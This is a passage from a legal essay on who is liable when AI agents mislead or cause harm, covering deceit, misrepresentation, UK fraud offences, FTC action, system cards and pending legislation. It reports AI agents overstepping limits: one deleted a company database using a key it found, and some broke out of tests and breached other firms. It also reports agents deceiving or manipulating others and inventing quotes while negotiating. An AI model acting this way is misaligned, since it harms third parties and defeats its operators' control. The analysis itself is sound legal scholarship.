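American federal law makes it easier to convict a company because the guilty employee need not be senior. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court held that a company can be criminally liable for what its agents do within the scope of their employment. Later courts have also required that the employee intended, at least in part, to benefit the company. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld a conviction even though the employee had disobeyed company policy. If an American firm's technician noticed the false messages and let them continue to increase sales, his intent could be enough to convict the firm of fraud.

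If no employee noticed anything, American prosecutors face nearly the same obstacle as English ones. *Bank of New England* allowed a jury to combine what several employees knew, but courts are wary of combining employees' knowledge to establish dishonest intent. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil case about false claims for government money, another appeals court overturned a verdict because the jury might have combined what innocent employees knew. Bant's and Diamantis's theories of corporate states of mind would remove this obstacle, but neither country's criminal courts have adopted them for AI.

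### Failing to prevent a fraud that nobody committed

Under section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organisation is guilty of an offence if a person associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. The offence came into force in September 2025 and seems designed for companies whose managers know too little, because nobody in management has to know about the fraud. An organisation is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. It has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none.

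The offence of failing to prevent fraud does not cover the investor messages if no human did anything fraudulent. An associated person can be an employee, an agent, a subsidiary or anyone else who performs services for the organisation. The AI system performs a service, but it cannot commit a crime. Without an underlying fraud, the firm has not committed the offence, even if it had no safeguards. A section 89 offence would not count as the underlying fraud either, because it is not on the list of fraud offences to which section 199 applies.

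Prosecutors could instead look for an employee who committed fraud under the Fraud Act 2006. A person making a false representation need only know that it "might be" untrue or misleading, but he must also act dishonestly and intend to make a gain or cause a loss. A technician who saw complaints about the messages and left the system running to earn a bonus could meet those requirements, if a court accepts that he made the representation. His dishonesty could make the firm liable, although he is far too junior to be its directing mind. A software supplier that provides the messages as a service on the firm's behalf could also be an associated person, but somebody at the supplier would have to be dishonest.

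The offence therefore gives firms a reason to prevent dishonesty among their staff but not to supervise their software. Parliament could change this by applying section 199 to conduct that would be fraud if a person had done it knowingly. Prosecutors would then not have to prove that anyone had a guilty mind, and a firm could still defend itself by proving that it had sensible controls.

### Careless and innocent falsehoods

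The supplier who was told about the invented quote has a better claim under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967 than in deceit. Under that section, someone who enters a contract because of the other party's false statement can claim damages without proving dishonesty or carelessness. The other party avoids liability only by proving that it had "reasonable ground to believe and did believe" the statement up to the time the contract was made.

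In deceit, the supplier has to prove what the retailer thought, so its claim fails if nobody there thought about the statement. Under the 1967 Act, the retailer has to prove that it honestly believed the statement. Because nobody there read the message, it has no witness who believed that a competitor had offered the goods for £8. It might argue that its general trust in the agent is enough, but that would stretch the words of the statute, and the retailer would still need reasonable grounds for that trust.

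Young (2026), in *When chatbots mislead*, argues that autonomous AI challenges the law of misrepresentation because that law depends on human intention and agency. Deceit does depend on them, but liability under the Misrepresentation Act 1967 depends on them much less. Even an innocent misrepresentation can allow the other party to rescind the contract, so that each side returns what it received, although a court may award damages instead.

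The Misrepresentation Act 1967 does not help someone who never contracted with the party that misled him. He would have to sue for negligent misstatement, which English courts have recognised since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). He must show that the defendant assumed responsibility for the statement and that it was reasonable to rely on it, so a warning about errors matters more here than under the Act. A court would also have to decide what testing and monitoring a careful deployer would have done.

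Financial regulation may be simpler still for the investor messages. A firm regulated by the FCA must ensure that what it tells clients is fair, clear and not misleading, and it can break this rule even if nobody knew the message was false. But an investor cannot sue for breach of the rule if the firm took reasonable steps to comply. For a firm that sends thousands of unread messages, those steps would presumably include checking some of them.

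### The FTC and "rogue" agents

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. Reed Smith describes the standard as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The standard does not require intent. The Air Canada chatbot's promise of a refund would probably have met it, because the promise affected whether Moffatt bought the tickets and a reasonable customer would have believed it.

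The FTC has proposed a more cautious approach to inaccurate AI output in general. On 1 July 2026 it published a draft policy statement aimed mainly at companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological purposes. The FTC says this distortion may contradict what companies have told consumers about their products. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that, under the draft, incorrect outputs are not necessarily illegal by themselves. But a company may deceive consumers if it misrepresents how likely errors are or designs the system to pursue objectives that users would not reasonably expect.

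That caution makes sense for a general chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle, but less sense for an agent that sells its deployer's products, because a false claim about a product or a refund is an ordinary sales claim whoever wrote it. The draft is about what consumers expect of AI systems, and does not suggest that a shop can make false promises because a program wrote them.

Speaking on 25 September about agents that companies describe as having gone "rogue", FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). He said that when companies had claimed to have lost control of a system, its records later showed that it had followed its instructions. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) summarises his position as holding the human operators accountable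 instead of the tools. On 30 September, Reuters reported that the FTC had opened an industry-wide investigation into possible dangers to consumers (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

Ferguson's factual claim is too broad. Brinsa describes an incident in April 2026 in which a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent broke its explicit safety rules. It was able to delete the database because it found an access key in an unrelated file and the cloud provider did not ask for a second confirmation. In the UK AISI incident, nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. People gave both agents the access they used but did not ask for what the agents did with it.

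The FTC can act against a deployer even if Ferguson's claim is false. If an agent misleads consumers about a refund, the practice is deceptive whether the agent followed its instructions or ignored them. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, also thinks that consumer protection liability extends to what autonomous agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may not reach as far.

It is less certain how far Ferguson would go against companies that only supply the technology. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC took action against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. He argued that a provider should not be liable merely because customers might misuse a product that also had lawful uses, but could be if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use it to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. Brinsa notes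 that no statute, rule or court decision has yet adopted Ferguson's September remarks.

The FTC can order a firm to stop its agent's false promises without showing that anyone knew of them, but it may have to prove what the firm should have known before it can recover what customers paid. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the agency's practice of obtaining refunds directly from a federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. For deception that breaks no specific FTC rule, the agency must now normally obtain an order through its own proceedings, then satisfy a court that a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

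## What deployers and developers can be taken to know

The retailer whose agent invented a competing quote might know that AI agents sometimes lie, that this agent invents quotes when it bargains, or that the £8 quote it cited to one supplier was false. Almost everyone in business knows that agents sometimes lie, but probably nobody at the retailer knows about the £8 quote until the supplier complains. Whether the supplier can win, and on what claim, depends on how specific the retailer's knowledge has to be.

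### How specific the knowledge must be

Negligence requires the least proof of knowledge. A claimant who is owed a duty of care must prove that a reasonable firm would have foreseen this kind of harm and taken precautions, but not that anyone actually knew of the risk. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy was burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps within a child's reach. Similarly, a firm that should have expected its agent to mislead people about prices cannot escape liability merely because it could not have foreseen the particular false statement.

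Recklessness depends on what a person actually thought, and criminal law and the law of deceit define it differently. Suppose the retailer tests its agent in 200 simulated negotiations, finds invented quotes in three, and then uses it in 2,000 real ones. It can expect invented quotes in about 30 of those and be practically certain of at least one. If the manager had seen the test results and were prosecuted for a crime of recklessness, he could not deny that he was aware of the risk. He would also struggle to argue that taking the risk was reasonable if the retailer could have caught the invented quotes by checking each message against the quotes it had received.

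Deceit depends on whether he believed the particular statement. He could know that some messages would be false and still truthfully say that he believed any given one, because 98.5% of the negotiations in the test were honest. He could not truthfully say that if the test had found invented quotes in 60% of negotiations.

Statistics alone rarely prove actual knowledge. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), an American appeals court considered a rule that protects websites from copyright claims unless they know of infringing material. YouTube's employees had estimated that 75–80% of the videos streamed contained copyrighted material. The court held that such estimates alone did not remove the protection, because that required knowledge of particular infringing clips.

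Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law on civil wrongs, a person who is practically certain that an act will cause harm normally counts as intending it, but only if the harm will fall on a particular victim or a small group. Without that limit, anyone who built a railway knowing that some workers would be hurt would count as injuring them intentionally. But the limit favours large operations. A retailer whose agent misleads 30 unidentified suppliers out of 2,000 may be in a better position than one whose agent misleads its only supplier.

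| What the manager knew | Negligence | Recklessness | Actual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents sometimes lie | Enough if a reasonable firm would have taken precautions | Only if it was unreasonable to use the agent unchecked | No |
| This agent invents quotes in this kind of negotiation | Yes, if he did nothing about it | Probably, if he did nothing about it | Not usually, unless he wanted it to |
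| This quote was invented | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The exception in the middle row covers a manager who tells the agent to invent quotes, since the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce does not think he needs to have seen the exact words. The *Quoine* majority's programmer test has a similar exception for a programmer who foresees a kind of mistake and sets out to exploit it.

### What the deployer has read

Most deployers start with only general knowledge. Five common kinds of evidence can make it more specific:

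| Evidence | What a deployer who reads it learns | What it may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's risk report | How the model behaved in the developer's tests | Whether it behaves that way in the deployer's work |
| The deployer's own tests | How often the agent lies in this task | Which real messages are false |
| A complaint | That one past message was probably false | Whether the agent is still making such claims |
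| An automatic alert | That something is wrong now | Whether the alert is a false alarm |
| The agent's log | What the agent told a particular person | Whether it was true, unless somebody compares it with the facts |

The timing of an alert matters as much as its content. An alert that reaches a trader before a sale can prove that he knew of a mistake when the contract was made. If he reads it only after the sale, it proves only what he knew afterwards, which is too late on the *Quoine* majority's approach. When a system sends a continuing series of messages, a complaint about one message can make the firm reckless about later ones.

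Developers often publish their risk reports as "system cards", which describe a model's abilities and the results of safety tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reported that in a test with several agents, the model was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive the other participants when told to focus single-mindedly on a narrow goal. Anthropic advised developers to take more care with such instructions than with earlier models. The card also reported that the model sometimes took risky actions without permission while coding or using a computer. In one case it used an access token that it knew belonged to somebody else.

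A retailer who read that card and then told Opus 4.6 to do "whatever it takes" to cut costs would know that this model tends to deceive others when given this type of instruction in a similar task. If the agent then invented quotes, the retailer could hardly argue that this kind of lie was unforeseeable, and a court might well find the retailer reckless. If the retailer had asked only for a fair price, the card would be weaker evidence, because Anthropic linked the deception to single-minded instructions. In either case, the retailer would not know that a particular quote was false.

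A retailer who never opened the card has no actual knowledge of its contents. Constructive knowledge depends on what a reasonable deployer would have read. The card is more than 200 pages long, and a small shop that buys a finished product may not know which model is inside. A bank that builds its own agent on the model has less excuse for not reading it. Knowledge from a card also goes out of date when the supplier changes the model, as the uneven record of later Claude versions in Andon Labs' tests shows.

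### The advantage of not looking

If a firm is liable only for faults it actually knows about, it can save money by not testing for them. Suppose that testing an agent costs £20,000, correcting a fault costs £50,000, and the uncorrected fault would cost suppliers £500,000. A retailer that doesn't test pays nothing, because it never learns of the fault. One that tests pays £20,000, and must then either pay another £50,000 or risk liability for the £500,000. The incentive reverses if the law also makes the retailer liable for faults a reasonable test would have found, because testing and correction then cost £70,000, while not testing costs £500,000.

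An article in Lawfare argues that the threat of judgments and costly settlements can push AI companies towards safer practices. That is plausible for negligence claims, which are the article's main focus. But where liability requires actual knowledge, the same threat can push companies to avoid gaining that knowledge.

The Taskforce's final view on defamation also gives businesses a reason not to review what their AI systems say, though a weaker one. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce thinks a business is more likely to count as the publisher of an AI system's statement if somebody there manually reviews it first, or if the business deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public. A company that runs a public chatbot would therefore gain little by no longer reading its answers.

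Wilful blindness only partly corrects the incentive, because it requires a person to already have a fairly definite suspicion. In *Manifest Shipping v Uni-Polaris* (2001), an insurance dispute about a fire on a ship, Lord Scott said the suspicion must be "firmly grounded and targeted on specific facts". The doctrine is therefore easier to use against a firm that started testing its agent than against one that never did. For example, a retailer that plans 200 tests, sees two invented quotes in the first ten and cancels the rest has a much more definite suspicion than a retailer that has never tested its agent and suspects only what everyone else does.

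The doctrine of wilful blindness works better against a firm that arranges for an investigation to fail. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a manufacturer copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that this was wilful blindness. A deployer that orders a safety test of its negotiating agent but tells the testers to leave out negotiations would risk the same finding.

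A firm's duty to monitor its trading does not depend on whether it suspects an error. A 2017 EU regulation requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to monitor their orders in real time and receive alerts within five seconds of a problem. They must also have controls that block or cancel orders outside set price limits, and high-frequency traders must keep records of their orders for five years. A firm that ignored these duties would break the law even if it had no idea that its system was selling at absurd prices. The rules cover instruments such as shares and futures, so they would not have applied to B2C2's sales of ETH. A breach also does not prove that the firm knew of a buyer's mistake, so a court might let the trade stand even if a regulator fined the firm.

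Record-keeping duties matter because the ordinary rules of litigation do not require a firm to create records. The US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure require parties to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information once they expect a lawsuit. If a party loses that information, a judge can tell the jury to assume it was unfavourable, but only if the party meant to deprive the other side of it. Neither rule covers an agent's log that the firm never switched on, because there was no information to preserve. Even a compulsory log gives nobody knowledge until somebody reads it, so a record-keeping rule needs either a duty to review the records or a standard based on what a reviewer would have seen.

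Many companies would object that this makes their own safety work a legal risk. An engineer who writes "the agent invents quotes in 1.5% of negotiations" has created the claimant's best evidence. Companies respond to that risk by discouraging such language. In a 2008 training presentation, for example, General Motors told employees not to use words such as "defect" when writing about possible safety problems. American regulators made the slides public in 2014, during the scandal over the company's faulty ignition switches. Staff who cannot call something a defect will find it harder to warn their managers about it.

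Legislators could protect firms that disclose what they find. In the United States, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would give certain AI developers immunity from civil liability in return for publishing information about their models. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, developers would have to publish known failure modes and report newly discovered flaws within 30 days. A developer that missed the deadline or acted recklessly would lose its protection. Doctors and lawyers who used the systems would remain liable to their patients and clients. The bill has made little progress since it was introduced in the Senate on 12 June 2025, and AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors.

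Immunity encourages developers to disclose flaws, but it disadvantages people harmed by a flaw the developer disclosed and did not fix. Courts already use a narrower protection for repairs. Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use a company's later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence. Extending that protection to tests done after an incident would encourage firms to investigate without excusing the original harm.

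The objection is strongest when the law is harsher on a firm that tested its system than on one that did not. It loses most of its force if a firm that did not test is liable for whatever a competent test would have found, because the firm then gains nothing by not testing. Experts could often establish what the test would have shown by rerunning the same version of the agent. But a manager who read the result and did nothing should still be punished more than one who was merely careless, and that difference will always give some firms a reason not to test.

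### What the developer knows and the deployer does not

The developer and deployer of a negotiating agent usually know different things. The developer has tested the model in many settings and may have heard complaints from other customers, so it knows more about the model's tendency to lie. But it does not know what quotes the retailer has received, and only the retailer's records show that the £8 quote does not exist.

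A court will not normally combine what a software supplier knows with what the retailer knows, because selling software to the retailer does not by itself make the supplier its agent. In *Armstrong v Strain*, the court refused to combine even the knowledge of an owner and his agent. The position may differ if the supplier runs the negotiations on the retailer's behalf, because it is then much closer to being an agent.

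A developer that publishes a system card shares some of its knowledge with deployers. The card is evidence that the developer knew of a risk, but also that it gave a warning. A deployer that ignores the warning weakens any claim against the developer. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that damages may be reduced if a user ignores warnings or fails to intervene when errors first appear.

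The Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". It adds that much depends on the system's abilities and autonomy, and on how closely someone supervised it or should have. Pinsent Masons concludes that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. This makes sense because a deployer has fewer chances to catch a mistake when the system acts alone. But the Taskforce's statement also covers deployers, and a deployer that gives an agent great freedom and no supervision increases its own risk of liability.

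Because the limit is worded "of the kind", a developer need not foresee the specific thing its system does. It may be unable to predict what its agent will write to a supplier and still know from its tests that some messages will be false. Without those words, a developer might argue that nothing an AI system does is foreseeable. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, the Taskforce's draft defined AI as technology that is autonomous, which included having an unpredictable relationship between input and output.

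The Taskforce's view probably helps the misled supplier less than it first appears to. The supplier has lost money but suffered no injury or property damage, and the English law of negligence rarely compensates such a loss unless the defendant assumed responsibility towards the claimant. The retailer may have done so by sending an agent to negotiate, but the developer probably has not, because it has never heard of the supplier. A claimant would have a better chance against the developer if an autonomous agent had physically damaged their equipment.

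If both companies were careless and owed a duty, the claimant may not have to separate their contributions. Mishcon de Reya notes that when several careless parties contribute to a single harm, English courts sometimes accept proof that each made a material contribution, even if no contribution was enough alone. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI. Some duties make knowledge irrelevant. A hospital must ensure that its patients receive safe treatment, so it is likely to be liable for harm from an AI system even if it chose and used the system carefully. Ordinary traders do not owe one another a comparable duty.

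The Taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be held responsible for a bad actor's misuse of an AI system unless the system was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for them to be held responsible. A trader who tells a general-purpose model to write deceptive messages would therefore probably bear the blame alone.

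Sometimes the developer is also the deployer. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, describes models from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke out of tests and breached other organisations, and writes that nobody could yet say who was liable. If the developer was running the test, the split in knowledge is less of a problem, because the same company trained the agent and put it to work. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, which explains a US Senate bill, defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, "including a developer". The bill would make developers liable for defective design and for failing to warn.

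### Contracts that leave the loss with the deployer

A deployer may be unable to recover what it paid the people harmed, even when the developer's model caused the problem. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that suppliers commonly provide software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy. Any promise to cover third-party claims usually concerns intellectual property, not what an agent says or does. Standard terms also tend to exclude lost profits and lost data, and to cap the supplier's total liability at the fees the customer paid.

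Suppose a retailer pays £60,000 for an agent whose invented quotes oblige it to pay suppliers £1 million. If the contract caps the developer's liability at the fees paid, the retailer is left at least £940,000 short. If the contract also excludes liability for third-party claims, the retailer recovers nothing from the developer. The suppliers can still sue the retailer, because they never agreed to its contract with the developer. In England, the retailer could argue that the exclusions are unreasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 if it dealt on the developer's standard terms, but courts are reluctant to relieve one large business of terms it agreed with another.

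These contracts also affect what the deployer can know. Clifford Chance warns that customers may have no right to see logs, suspend the agent or get the supplier's help with an investigation. A retailer without that access cannot read the logs that would reveal the lies. That may help it deny actual knowledge, but a court could find it careless to have let an agent negotiate under a supplier contract that made supervision impossible. Clifford Chance suggests that customers who spend enough should bargain for audit rights and higher liability caps, and that others should limit what the agent can do without human approval.

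The *Product Liability Model Bill One-Pager* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, would void contracts between businesses that shift the liability of a frontier developer (one that builds the most advanced models) onto others. Where a developer, distributor and deployer are all liable, any one of them could have to pay the victim in full, and they would then divide the loss according to their actual contributions. That would protect deployers with little bargaining power, though a deployer that ignored a clear warning would still bear its share.

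### California removes one excuse

California acted on a narrower point with Assembly Bill 316, which the governor approved on 13 October 2025. The bill added a section to the state's Civil Code, in effect since 1 January 2026, that the law firm Baker Botts calls "narrow but targeted". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, labour unions supported the bill, while the technology group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

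Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". If the retailer's agent misled a Californian supplier, the retailer could not use the defense that the agent had acted on its own.

The section does not make the retailer liable. Defendants can still raise any other defence and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The supplier must still prove every element of its claim. If the supplier alleges fraud, the retailer can reply that none of its people knew the quote was false. That reply denies the knowledge required for fraud and does not blame the agent's autonomy.

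Foreseeability leaves the most room for argument. The statute doesn't let a developer argue that the model did it by itself, but the developer can still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the model to do it. The evidence for both arguments may be almost identical, so a judge will have to separate them, probably by asking whether the developer is denying that it was careless or claiming that the model's independence excuses it. If the developer denies that it was careless, a system card that describes similar behaviour would be powerful evidence against it.

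### The SAFE AI Act

The California law does not help a victim when everyone took reasonable care. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if careful use of AI agents still leaves a risk to third parties. An alternative is strict liability, under which the defendant pays however careful it was. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026) would impose it on frontier developers, but only for catastrophic harm, so it would not cover a supplier who lost £1,000.

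The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, introduced in Congress by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, may reach further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Deceit claims usually fail because the developer never meant the model to lie, but under the bill that would hardly be a defence. The bill's effect would still depend largely on whether developers could avoid liability by proving reasonable care, and on whether purely financial losses counted.

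The sponsors' announcement of 19 November 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentioned safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties, but not lawsuits by third parties. Compulsory incident reports could matter almost as much to claimants as liability provisions, because a developer that has reported an agent's misconduct to the government cannot later deny knowing about it. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, so California could keep its own rule.

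*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a separate draft, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm from their agents. It dates from October 2026.

Neither proposal is law. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released it on 2 December 2026 as a discussion draft, a version for comment that they have not yet formally introduced. Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until mid-2028.
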